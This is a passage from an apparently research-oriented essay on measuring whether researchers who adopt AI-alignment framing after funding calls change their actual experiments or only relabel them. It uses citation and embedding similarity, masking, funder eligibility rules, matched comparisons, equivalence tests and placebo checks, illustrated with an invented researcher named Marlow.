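Other measures need less judgment. One is the overlap in datasets and benchmarks between two papers, which is the number that both use divided by the number that either uses. If Marlow used two image collections in 2019 and the same two plus a third in 2025, the overlap is 2/3.

The lists are often incomplete. *Specialized Document Embeddings for Aspect-based Similarity of Research Papers* (Ostendorff, Blume and colleagues, 2022) used 157,606 papers from Papers with Code, a site that labeled machine learning papers by task, method and dataset, but only 37,604 of them entered the dataset comparison. The study also dropped any label that more than 100 papers had, since sharing such a common label is weak evidence that two papers are similar. The method label "softmax", a routine step in many models, applied to 5,324 papers. The most popular image collections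 have the same problem, because two papers can use the same collection and have nothing else in common.

Overlap in data can also mislead in either direction. A researcher can use an old dataset to study a new question. Conversely, if Marlow ran her 2019 attack on a language model, she would need text instead of images, so the overlap would fall to zero even though her question stayed the same.

Reference lists have the advantage that nearly every paper has one. Ryan Hill and colleagues used them in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025) to measure how far scientists and inventors move from their previous work. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal and compared the counts with those from the author's earlier papers. Across millions of papers and patents, they found that the further people moved, the less impact their new work had.

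The comparison uses cosine similarity. If **a** and **b** are two lists of numbers, then:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

For citation counts, the result is 1 if both papers cite the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Here are made-up counts for Marlow, grouped by area to keep the table short:

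| References to work in | 2019 paper | 2025 paper | 2019 attack run on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| General machine learning | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alignment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Language processing | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Distance from 2019 paper | | 0.07 | 0.62 |

The measure works well for the 2025 paper. The ten alignment references in its new introduction barely change the distance, because the other forty references are the same as before. But the measure gives a large distance between the 2019 paper and the attack on a language model, even though the question and most of the method are unchanged. A large distance shows that Marlow is reading a different literature, which may be only because she is studying a different system.

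The result also depends on whether the researcher counts journals or fields. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of Hill and colleagues' study under an earlier title, questions their decision to count journals. The choice matters a lot in machine learning because a conference like NeurIPS publishes work on both image classifiers and alignment, so Marlow could change her subject completely and still cite the same few conferences.

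Bibliographic coupling, which counts the individual papers that two reference lists share, avoids this problem. But machine learning researchers mostly cite recent work, so two papers written six years apart will share few references even if their experiments are identical. Da Silva and colleagues combined coupling with co-citation, the number of later papers that cite both. Co-citations take years to build up, and later authors may have cited a paper based on its introduction.

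Quite different measures of a change of field can lead to the same overall finding. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) compares three measures for people applying to PhD programs outside their previous field: whether the field changed at all, how rarely applicants make that particular move, and how much the fields differ in language. The average move lowered the chance of admission by 1.09, 0.87 and 0.80 percentage points respectively. However, measures that agree on an average can still disagree about many individual cases, which matters here because relabeling is judged one paper at a time.

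### Separating purpose from mechanism

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity works on embeddings as it does on citation counts, except that it can also be negative. Comparing embeddings of whole papers gives a single score that combines different kinds of similarity. According to *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which uses embeddings to compare scientists' requests for time on research equipment, proposals can have similar embeddings because they share goals, methods or even a writing style.

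*Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (Hope and Kittur, 2017) gives a way to split the score into purpose (what a product is good for) and mechanism (how it works). For each of 8,500 consumer product ideas, four crowd workers highlighted the parts of the description about purpose and the parts about mechanism. Hope and Kittur computed an embedding for each from the highlighted words, then trained a neural network to predict both embeddings for descriptions that nobody had highlighted.

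To test the embeddings, they ranked pairs of products by similarity and checked how many of the closest 1% other workers had marked as analogous. The share was 74% for mechanism alone and 67% for purpose alone, compared with 63% for the best conventional method. The workers sometimes marked pairs that were only superficially alike, which probably raised the conventional methods' scores.

With two embeddings, one for mechanism and one for purpose, we can search for products that have the same mechanism but a different purpose. The search picks the product closest in mechanism among those whose distance in purpose is above some threshold. Applied to one author's papers, this search could find relabeled work, but it would also pick out papers that use an old technique to study a new question, because "purpose" covers both what an experiment tests and the larger cause it serves.

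Chan, Chang and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to research papers in *SOLVENT* and made the missing distinction between background and purpose. Annotators marked four things in each abstract: background (the higher-level problem), purpose (the specific thing the researchers wanted to do or know), mechanism and findings. In Marlow's 2025 paper, the background is the danger of AI systems with goals nobody gave them, and the purpose is to keep a classifier accurate under attack. She relabeled her work if only the background changed after 2019, but redirected it if the purpose changed, even with the same mechanism.

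Chan and colleagues tried this on the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 social computing papers. One team member went through the pairs by hand and found 259 that were analogous. Of the 1% of pairs with the most similar purpose and mechanism, 92% were among those 259. The share was 67% using embeddings of whole abstracts and 84% using a version that merged background with purpose.

In one case, only the measures that separated background from purpose detected the similarity between two papers. One was about organizing ideas in online creative communities, and the other about rating workers in online labor markets. Their backgrounds had little in common, but both relied on members of a community judging each other's contributions.

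However, the closest 1% is only about 12 pairs, so the gap between 92% and 84% is a single pair. Among the closest 15%, the merged version did slightly better (43% to 40%). The study reasonably supports separating purpose and mechanism from the rest of an abstract, but it only weakly supports the finer split between background and purpose, which matters most for relabeling.

People also find that split hard to make. Freelance writers whom Chan and colleagues hired to do the highlighting matched the researchers' labels for purpose 68% of the time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, matched them 42% of the time and marked 21% of the background text as purpose. In a study of relabeling, someone who made that error would mistake Marlow's new motivation for a new research question and count her as redirected.

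Later work has replaced the highlighting with trained models. Ostendorff and colleagues trained separate embeddings for task, method and dataset on pairs of papers that shared a label. Under the method embedding, 41% of a typical paper's ten nearest neighbors shared a method label with it, compared with 8% under SPECTER, a widely used general embedding. The 50 nearest papers under SPECTER overlapped with the 50 nearest under the specialized embeddings by 17% for dataset, 12% for task and only 5% for method. So a general embedding captures little about method, and someone using one might well miss that Marlow's method hadn't changed.

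A shared method can also be trivial. For a paper that used generated text to improve sentiment detection, the method embedding returned papers on classifying companies and on predicting suicide from DNA data. They all used the same standard technique for plotting data.

Oo (2026), in *Beyond Single-Score Ranking*, had GPT-4o mini grade 5,891 pairs of papers from 0 to 3, once for how similar their problems were and once for their methods. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation between the model's grades and a person's (1 means the same order) was 0.61 for problems and 0.44 for methods. Experts who graded papers for an earlier benchmark had agreed with each other less at first, at 0.45 and 0.31, so much of the difficulty lies in the task. The model also initially graded methods as too similar when both papers came from the same area. Oo reports that better instructions fixed this, but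 a different model would need to be checked again. A model with this bias could miss a real change in Marlow's methods if she kept working on images.

*SemCSE-Multi* (2025) uses a separate embedding for each aspect of a paper. These embeddings mostly tracked similarity in their own aspect and not in the others, but the one for a paper's recommendations tracked its aspect only weakly. *UniFAR* (2026) describes comparing the background, method and results of one paper with all three in another, which gives nine scores. This could reveal that a technique Marlow merely used in 2019 had become her subject of study in 2025.

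### From abstracts to code

Nearly all of these embedding studies used only titles and abstracts, which are poor evidence of what researchers did. Ostendorff and colleagues suspect that method had so little influence on their general embeddings because abstracts emphasize tasks and datasets and leave out the details of method. Chan and colleagues noticed that short abstracts sometimes left out the mechanism to make room for the motivation. Oo merged the top two grades for method because abstracts didn't reliably show whether two papers used the same architecture or only related ones.

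The full text, especially the results tables, shows what the researchers varied, what they measured and what they compared their results with. If Marlow's 2025 tables have the same columns as her 2019 tables but better numbers, she has probably asked the same question again.

Code is an even better source for some details, such as which data and model the researcher loaded, how far her attack could change each pixel and how she computed the score. If she copied the 2019 code and replaced only the model and the training scheme, her new introduction does little to change what the paper does. But many researchers release only part of their code or none of it, and readers can't learn much from code about why someone wanted the number it produces.

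### Masking the alignment vocabulary

Even the methods section of a paper may contain sentences about alignment, and these push its embedding away from the author's earlier work. Masking is a way to find out how much of the distance comes from the vocabulary alone. The steps are:

1. Compute the similarity between the new paper and the author's earlier ones.
2. Replace terms like "alignment", "misaligned" and "AI safety" with a neutral word in all of them.
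3. Compute the similarity again.

If the papers now look alike, most of the difference between them was in vocabulary. Otherwise, something else changed, and the coded forms can help identify it.

A toy version with word counts instead of embeddings shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Suppose Marlow's 2019 paper uses "attack" six times, "accuracy" four times and "driving" three times. Her 2025 paper uses "attack" and "accuracy" as often as before, but replaces "driving" with five uses of "alignment". The cosine similarity is 0.76. Without "alignment", it rises to 0.92. It reaches 1 only when "driving" is removed too, because the 2019 paper was framed around self-driving cars. A study that masks only the alignment vocabulary will therefore underestimate how similar the experiments are. It needs to mask the vocabulary of the earlier motivation too.

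It is also easy to mask too little or too much. A word list would miss "systems that pursue goals nobody gave them", which contains no obvious keyword. But "reward hacking" may be exactly what an experiment measured, and removing it would hide a real change. Removing whole sentences of motivation and keeping the terms for what was measured works better, though someone has to decide which sentences are motivation, preferably without knowing which paper came first.

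Deleting text also changes an embedding in ways unrelated to alignment. As a check, one can delete the same amount of randomly chosen text from each paper several times. If masking the alignment vocabulary raises the similarity no more than the random deletions do, the result is not evidence of relabeling. Nobody seems to have published error rates for masking on alignment papers, so for now it is best used to select papers for a person to read.

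### Using a funder's rules as a checklist

None of these measures shows whether new experiments have anything to do with alignment. Judging that requires an outside standard for experiments rather than wording, which funders sometimes supply. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call for proposals, sets eligibility rules for individual research areas, and many of these rules specify what kind of evidence a project must produce.

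In its research area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, Open Philanthropy requires projects to look for inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal. Inputs that make it hallucinate, misunderstand or slip up don't count, because Open Philanthropy expects such mistakes to become rarer as developers make models more capable. It concedes that the distinction isn't sharp, but has in mind a model whose actions serve some goal at several points in time or across variations of the situation. It also prefers work on agents, on behavior that developers clearly tried to forbid, and on inputs that could trigger such behavior by accident.

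Applying the rule means checking whether a paper's experiments could distinguish a competent violation from a mistake. Marlow's classifier experiments couldn't, because a classifier that mislabels a stop sign has made a mistake and has no goal it could pursue over several steps. The rule also helps with the middle case, in which she runs her 2019 attack on a language model and counts how often the output changes. That experiment would fail even though it uses the right kind of system. The agent experiments would pass if the agent carried out forbidden tasks from start to finish and kept doing so when she varied the details.

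A project on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, qualifies only if it tests whether an adversary who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but not the deleted information, can recover that information. Suppose a privacy researcher used to delete customers' records from models and test the result by asking the models questions. If he now deletes facts about viruses and tests the result in the same way, his project doesn't qualify, because his standard of evidence is the same. He would have to hand over the weights and let someone try to recover the facts.

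Some rules separate old work from new less well. For example, projects in the area on alternatives to adversarial training must improve the worst-case behavior of a single model instead of surrounding it with filters and monitors, but Marlow was already trying to improve a single model in 2019.

Applicants can read these rules too, but satisfying the one on competent violations requires different experiments, which take far more work than a new introduction. The checklist's main weakness is that it measures fit with one funder's priorities. A mathematician working on alignment theory would fail the rule on competent violations without having relabeled anything, and someone who has studied misbehaving agents for years would pass without having changed direction. Readers should therefore use the checklist alongside the other measures and apply it to an author's earlier papers as well as the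 new ones.

### An old method can answer a new question

Most measures of technical content detect a paper's methods, data and literature more readily than its question, which is the main objection to using them. A researcher may contribute most by applying her existing method to an alignment problem. If Marlow's agent experiments reused the search procedure from her 2019 attack, her code would look familiar, a method embedding would put the two papers close together, and a careless reader might miss that the question was new.

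The question and the method therefore need separate scores, which should not be averaged because quite different papers can have the same average. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the agent paper might score 0.9 for method and 0.1 for question, for an average of 0.5. A paper that drifted halfway on both would have the same average, as would one that answers an old question with a fashionable new architecture and scores 0.1 for method and 0.9 for question.

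Scoring the question takes the most judgment. A simple test is whether the results table from the earlier paper, with new numbers, could answer the question in the later one. Marlow's 2019 table, filled in for a bigger classifier, would cover everything she tested in 2025, but no version of it would show whether an agent carries out tasks that its developers trained it to refuse. The test shows only whether the question is new for the author. Judging whether it is also new for the field is part of problem lineage and requires comparing it with other people's earlier work.

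## Comparing framing and content before and after funding

An analyst can't tell from Marlow's papers alone how unusual her record is. Machine learning changes quickly, and a colleague who started from the same experiments in 2019 and never mentioned alignment might have changed their work just as much, or as little, by 2025. The analyst has to compare her with many authors over the same years, including some who adopted alignment framing and some who didn't.

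### The design

The analyst picks a funding call, such as Open Philanthropy's in early 2025, and collects each author's papers from a period before it and a period after it. For each author she computes two numbers. One is the change in framing, meaning the share of the author's papers with an alignment purpose after the call minus the share before it. The other is the content distance:

C = 1 − cosine similarity between earlier and later work

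She can compute the similarity from citation counts, or from embeddings of the methods and results without the motivation. Either way, she first averages the author's papers within each period so that one odd paper doesn't determine the result.

Authors whose alignment share rose by more than some chosen amount are the adopters. She matches each of them with similar authors who didn't adopt the framing. Similar means the same subfield, career stage and rate of publication, and about the same amount of change in their work in the years before the call. All of these facts should predate the call, because anything that happened later could be a result of it. She then subtracts one group's average distance from the other's:

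D = C(adopters) − C(comparison group)

If the adopters use much more alignment framing and D is near zero, their work changed about as much as their colleagues' did, which suggests relabeling. If D is clearly positive, their work changed more, which suggests redirection.

C measures how far an author's work moved, but not in which direction. Someone who switched from robustness to protein folding and added a paragraph about alignment would have a large C. So the analyst also has to check what the adopters moved to, for example by applying a funder's eligibility rules to their later experiments. Quiet redirection causes the opposite error. If some of the comparison authors began testing agents for forbidden behavior but kept calling it "reliability", they raise C for the comparison group and make D too small.

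### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. Both adopting groups contain robustness researchers, and the comparison group contains similar researchers who kept their old framing.

| Group | Alignment share before | Alignment share after | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 4% | 6% | 0.20 | |
| Adopting group A | 5% | 60% | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Adopting group B | 5% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

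Group A's work moved a distance of 0.18, while that of robustness researchers who ignored alignment moved 0.20 over the same years. Group A's shift is therefore ordinary drift, and the group looks relabeled. Without the comparison group, an analyst might conclude that group A's members had begun to change direction. Group B adopted the new framing to the same extent as group A, but its work moved more than twice as far as the comparison group's.

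A group's average distance can be close to the usual one even when some of its members have changed direction. Suppose one in five members of another group moved 0.45 and the rest moved the usual 0.20. The group's average would be 0.25, and D would be only 0.05. The analyst should also plot the individual distances and read the papers of the authors who moved furthest.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove relabeling

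Suppose the analyst tests whether group A's D of −0.02 differs from zero and finds no significant difference. This doesn't show that the group relabeled its work, because a small or noisy study rarely produces a significant result even when D isn't zero. With a dozen adopters, the 90% confidence interval for D might run from −0.18 to 0.14, which includes zero but also differences large enough to count as redirection.

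To support a claim of relabeling, the analyst has to rule those differences out. She chooses a margin, the smallest difference that she would count as a real change, and checks whether the whole interval lies inside it. (Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and using a 90% interval corresponds to testing each end of the margin at the usual 5% level.) With a margin of 0.05 in either direction, there are several possible results:

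| 90% interval for D | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.045 to 0.005 | No meaningful difference in content, which supports relabeling |
| −0.18 to 0.14 | Undecided |
| 0.09 to 0.41 | The adopters moved further, which supports redirection |

She has to choose the margin before she sees the results. If she already knows that the interval runs up to 0.08, she can get a finding of relabeling by choosing a margin of 0.10, or avoid one by choosing 0.05.

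The margin shouldn't be set by habit either, since distances on different scales aren't comparable. Measured by citations, Marlow's relabeled paper was 0.07 from her 2019 paper, but an embedding might put them 0.02 or 0.30 apart. To set the margin, the analyst can show experts pairs of earlier and later papers by authors outside the study and ask whether the research question changed. The analyst can then find how far beyond ordinary drift a pair has to be before most experts say yes.

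### Correcting for labeling errors

The framing shares come from a person or a model that labels papers, and labelers make mistakes. A labeler's sensitivity is another name for its recall, here the share of alignment-framed papers that it finds. Its specificity is the share of all other papers that it correctly leaves out. The observed share mixes correct labels with false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

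Solving for the true share gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 marks 15% of papers as alignment research, then:

true share = (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 7%

In a set of 1,000 papers, about 71 have an alignment framing, and the labeler finds 57 of them. It also wrongly labels 93 of the other 929, so most of its 150 alignment labels are wrong despite a specificity of 90%. The share of wrong labels is highest when alignment papers are rare, as they are in most authors' records before a funding call.

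A before-and-after comparison removes some of this error, but only if the labeler is equally accurate in both periods. Suppose the true share stays at 7%, but the labeler's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 because "alignment" has come into general use for tuning chatbots. The observed share will rise from 15% to 24% although nobody has changed their framing. The analyst should therefore have people check separate samples for adopters and comparison authors in each period, and correct each share using the error rates from the matching sample.

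The formula corrects a group's share but doesn't identify which papers the labeler got wrong. Some "adopters" will be authors whose framing never changed, and they dilute D. If half of group B were misclassified and had moved only 0.20, the true adopters would need to have moved 0.70 for the group to average 0.45. Checking every supposed adopter by hand is slow, but there are far fewer of them than papers.

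### How far money moves scientists

To interpret the test's results, it helps to know how readily scientists change topics for money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates this for biomedical researchers who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most of them choose their own topics in open competitions. The NIH also issues requests for applications (RFAs), which set aside money for a topic it has chosen, much as the alignment funders do.

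Myers measured the similarity between documents with an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine. For documents a and b, it multiplies the weight w of each topic j in one by its weight in the other and adds up the results:

Sim(a, b) = w₁ₐ × w₁ᵦ + w₂ₐ × w₂ᵦ + … + wₙₐ × wₙᵦ

A topic's weight is higher if the document mentions it often and few other documents mention it. Two papers on the same obscure virus therefore get a much higher similarity score than two papers whose only shared topic is cells.

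Myers used this measure to compare scientists' earlier publications with the aims of each RFA, across about 20.2 million scientist-RFA pairs. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. He then estimated how the chance of applying depended on the similarity and on the purse (the total money on offer).

A larger purse also attracts more rivals, which deters some scientists from applying, so the estimate understates how much money attracts applicants. To correct for this, Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and purse alone. He then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the number of rivals that scientist should expect, and estimated the model again with that number included. In one version, this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

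Similarity still mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to an RFA had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to the working paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer about four times as much money, an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money moves scientists about 1% further.

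One standard deviation isn't much. To illustrate it, Myers took a team that had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and found published papers to stand in for its next project. The nearest was a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys, was one step further away, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, still a suitable project for a virologist, was one step beyond that.

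If a modest change of topic costs this much and writing a new introduction takes an afternoon, an alignment call will probably attract mainly people who already work near its topic and people who can describe their work that way. Myers didn't test for the second group, and his measure can't distinguish them from people who really changed topic. The algorithm compared scientists' earlier publications with the objectives in their applications, so an applicant who had only reworded an existing plan would appear to have changed topic. If many did that, real changes of direction cost even more than he estimated.

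Getting researchers to change topics probably also costs less in AI than in biomedicine. A piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, whereas Marlow can download a language model and start attacking it the same day. NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs to fill gaps in their portfolio, which probably means topics that scientists find less attractive. Alignment has been getting more fashionable, so some researchers may have wanted to move there anyway. The NIH figures are a reason to be suspicious when many researchers suddenly move into alignment, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how much funding it takes to get robustness researchers to switch.

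### Which researchers to compare

D compares people who adopted a framing with people who didn't, so it can't show what the funding caused. To estimate the effect of funding, the analyst has to know who applied and who was funded, and her choice of comparison group determines which effect she measures.

| Comparison for alignment grantees | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicants to the same call | The effect of winning |
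| Similar researchers who never applied | Being interested, applying and winning, all together |
| Winners of grants with no set topic | The effect of restricting the topic, apart from the money |

The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They measured how similar researchers' topics were to the text of each call, matched applicants with comparable non-applicants and followed both groups over time. Applicants moved toward the call more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as funded ones. An analyst who compared only funded and rejected applicants would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that the calls left research unchanged.

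Writing a proposal may give people ideas that they pursue with or without the grant, or the applicants may already have been heading in that direction. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which. The difference matters a great deal for alignment calls, because if applying is enough to redirect people, a call that rejects more than nine applicants in ten could still change a field.

In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared funded energy scientists with matched controls and found that the funded scientists' work moved closer to the topic of their grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a US energy program that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for general calls. This is encouraging for funders who want to bring people into alignment from other areas. Given the Swedish result, though, it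 would be useful to know what rejected ARPA-E applicants did.

Studies that compare winners of targeted and untargeted grants have had mixed results. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant recipients and found that those with thematic grants changed their topics more. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, an analysis of Norwegian and Swiss programs, found no clear evidence of larger or more abrupt changes under targeted funding. The studies covered different programs and defined topics differently, so alignment researchers can't simply apply either result to their own field.

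All four studies measured topics from publications or their citations. They did not separately measure how researchers described the purpose of their work, so they can show that researchers moved toward a topic, but not whether their framing changed more than their experiments did.

### Other explanations for a change

An adopter who switched from images to text as AI research shifted toward language models may have a large C for reasons unrelated to alignment. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers with "language model" among their keywords at five large conferences. There were fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025.

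One remedy is to compare adopters with authors who also switched to language models but kept their old framing. If D is 0.25 in the full comparison and 0.03 among authors who all switched, most of the difference came from the new systems. But this comparison breaks the rule about matching only on facts from before the call. Open Philanthropy's listed projects concerned language models, so its money may have caused some of the switching, and holding switching fixed would hide that effect. Reporting both comparisons is safer, as is scoring the research question separately from the system.

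The meaning of "safety research" changed even under a fixed set of definitions. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while robustness, defenses, capability control and threat modeling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 shares are imprecise because they come from only 34 papers, but the later mix is clearly different. A robustness researcher who starts to write "safety" in 2025 is therefore using a label that now commonly covers such work.

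To account for changes in the field's vocabulary, the analyst should write one definition of alignment framing, based on the problem that authors say they address, and apply it to papers from every year with the dates hidden. She can also have one set of labelers apply the definition current in 2019 and another apply the one current in 2025 to the same papers. If Marlow's new paper counts as alignment research only under the 2025 definition, the change in her record is partly due to the field's vocabulary and partly to her.

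Researchers now draft much of their prose with language models, which use some words unusually often. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, notes that earlier work had found such words becoming more frequent in journal abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If adopters use these tools more than other authors do, their later papers could have different embeddings even if the experiments are the same. A model given the funder's call may also suggest an alignment motivation that the user would not have thought of.

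Some evidence suggests that AI writing has only a small effect on measured distance. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) compared researchers' proposals to two US agencies, the NIH and the National Science Foundation, in 2023–2025 with the same people's proposals from the previous two years. Proposals with more signs of AI writing were not significantly further from the researcher's earlier ones. This result does not rule out an effect, and it concerns proposals, not papers. A direct remedy is to have one model rewrite the methods and results of every paper, old and new, in the same plain style before computing embeddings.

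**New students and co-authors.** A professor's publication list can change because a doctoral student arrived with her own topic. In part of his analysis, Myers accounted for shared authorship by counting only papers on which the scientist was first or last author. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually the head of the lab. This rule works less well in machine learning, where customs on author order are looser than in biomedicine, and it still counts the student's project as the professor's. An analyst can also compute C from papers the professor wrote with at least one long-standing collaborator. If only the papers with new colleagues changed, the lab has probably added a line of work while continuing the old one.

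That addition may be what the grant paid for, so it would be wrong to discard it. In RoRI's analysis, papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the researcher's publications as a whole. Looking only at the grant's papers will exaggerate how much a researcher changed, while averaging over all of the researcher's papers can hide a small new project, so the results should include both numbers.

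After a funding call, the framing of papers can change a year or more before their content does. Researchers had designed many of the experiments in papers from late 2025 before they heard of a call issued that year, but they could still rewrite an introduction in the last week before submission. An analyst who looks too early will therefore overcount relabeling. She should leave a gap after the call, use the dates of preprints instead of conference publication, and plot D year by year to see whether it is still rising.

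Ending the comparison too early can also mislead. Madsen and Nielsen found that British grant recipients tended to return toward their original interests when the money ran out, under both thematic and untargeted grants. Myers, however, reports in his slides that changes among RFA winners lasted. If alignment grantees behave like the British ones, a study that ends with the grant will count temporary changes of topic as lasting ones.

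**Changes that came before the application.** Myers's results strongly show that people apply to calls that suit them. A robustness researcher may have started to test agents in 2023, found no money for it, and applied when a suitable call appeared. She did redirect her work, but before the call. Comparing her papers from before and after 2025 will either miss the change, because her "before" papers already include agents, or wrongly attribute it to the funder. The remedy is to date the first paper, preprint or code release in which the new question appears, and to set aside authors who had asked it before the call. Comparison with rejected applicants also helps, since many of them will have made the same early start.

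### Placebo dates and placebo labels

Nobody can list every alternative explanation, so analysts also run the test where there should be no effect. With a placebo date, the analyst pretends that the call came out earlier, say in 2021. She keeps the same adopters and comparison authors, uses only papers from before the real call, and recomputes D over periods of the same length. D should be about zero, because a call that did not yet exist can't have redirected anyone.

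Suppose that group B's D for the false date is 0.20. That would mean its members were already changing topics faster than their colleagues years before the alignment funding, leaving only 0.05 of their real D of 0.25 to explain. Matching authors on how much they changed before the call will automatically push the placebo result toward zero, so the false date has to fall in a period that the analyst didn't use for matching.

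With a placebo label, she keeps the real date but replaces the alignment framing with another one. She might look for authors who began over the same years to justify their work by its energy savings, match them with similar authors who didn't, and compute their D. If it is also 0.25, a large D may not be specific to alignment but typical of researchers who adopt any new motivation, perhaps because they are more restless or have bigger labs.

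A simpler version is to shuffle the labels "adopter" and "comparison" within each matched set and recompute D, repeating this at least a thousand times. This shows how large a D can arise by chance from these authors. If only three shuffles in a thousand reach 0.25, chance is a poor explanation for group B. But shuffling can't detect restlessness, so it doesn't replace the energy-savings test.

### Applying the design to AI safety

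As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed the same researchers before and after an alignment funding call and compared the change in their framing with the change in their experiments. Silva and Oduro's yearly figures are the closest in subject, but they describe each year's papers and don't track individual researchers.

The biggest obstacle is probably getting the list of applicants. Outsiders can see who won a grant and search for people who adopted the vocabulary, but only the funder knows who applied and was rejected. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project would be a good place to start, since its first round rejected hundreds of applicants.

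Even with that list, the samples are barely large enough. As an illustration, if each application had one lead researcher and content distance had a standard deviation of 0.15 between researchers, comparing the 60 winners with the 41 applicants who were shortlisted and rejected would give a 90% interval of about D ± 0.05. With a margin of 0.05, the analyst could hardly ever conclude that there was no meaningful difference, even if there was none. Using all of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants would narrow the interval to about D ± 0.03, which is enough if the measured D is very close to zero.

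The larger group is less similar to the winners because it includes proposals that the institute judged too weak to shortlist. But institute staff helped the shortlisted losers revise their proposals, as they did the winners, so some of the losers may have redirected their research without receiving any money. It is also early to make the comparison, since many papers from this round and Open Philanthropy's call have probably not come out yet. In the meantime, funders could ask applicants for permission to share their names with researchers, and an analyst could publish her margin and definitions before there are any results to fit them to.

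## What studies of relabeling in other fields found

People in other fields have checked whether a fashionable label fits the work under it, but nobody has run that comparison on alignment researchers. Software engineers have classified the problems their papers address, auditors have re-examined aid projects that governments tagged as climate-related, and economists have used tax returns to estimate how much of the spending that Chinese companies reported as research went to other things.

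### New tools for old problems in software engineering

In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) asked whether large language models had changed what software engineering researchers study or only the tools they use. They collected all 4,790 papers from the main research tracks of three leading conferences from 2018 to 2026, except for one conference's 2026 papers, which had not yet been published. The share of papers with AI as a central method or subject rose from 13% in 2018 to 55% in 2025.

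To find out whether the problems had changed too, they coded each paper's *problem lineage*, or how its problem relates to what the field had studied before. They sorted every paper, with or without AI, into one of 22 problem categories, such as program repair or test generation, and used the papers from 2018 to 2022 as a baseline. They then classified the problems in the 1,318 AI papers published from 2023 on, the years of the language-model wave. They called a problem established if it was already in the baseline, reframed if the paper substantially redefined an old problem, and new if it wasn't in the baseline. Applying a new model or technique to an old problem didn't make the problem new.

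| Year | Established | Reframed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 259 (97.4%) | 2 (0.8%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| 2024 | 285 (92.8%) | 0 | 22 (7.2%) |
| 2025 | 381 (90.5%) | 4 (1.0%) | 36 (8.6%) |
| 2026 (partial) | 296 (91.4%) | 1 (0.3%) | 27 (8.3%) |
| All | 1,221 (92.6%) | 7 (0.5%) | 90 (6.8%) |

Researchers did move between the old problems. Code generation grew from 3.9% of AI papers in the earlier period to 12.9% in the later one. Quality assurance for AI systems had more papers in the later period, 192 compared with 157, but its share fell from 25.3% to 14.6%.

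The 92.6% is not a rate of relabeling, because relabeling requires the method to stay the same as well as the problem. Someone who repaired programs with a small neural network in 2020 and repairs them with a language model in 2025 has kept the problem but changed the method, and will normally say so in the title. A lineage code would classify both that person's work and Marlow's 2025 paper as "established", so an analyst could tell them apart only by also measuring method and framing. The code also doesn't show whether a problem is new to the author, as testing agents would have been for Marlow in 2025.

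The 90 new papers are the ones closest to alignment. Fifty of them were about making language models and agents secure or dependable, with topics such as hallucinations, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). At most one of the 90 was about a problem that would have existed without language models.

The coding also looks most debatable for these papers. Software engineers were testing how neural networks fail long before 2023, and a quarter of the earlier AI papers were about quality assurance for AI systems. A coder could reasonably call jailbreaks a new problem, a reframed one or the old problem of hostile inputs. The result also depends on how finely the map divides the field, since a broad category like "security" can cover almost any topic.

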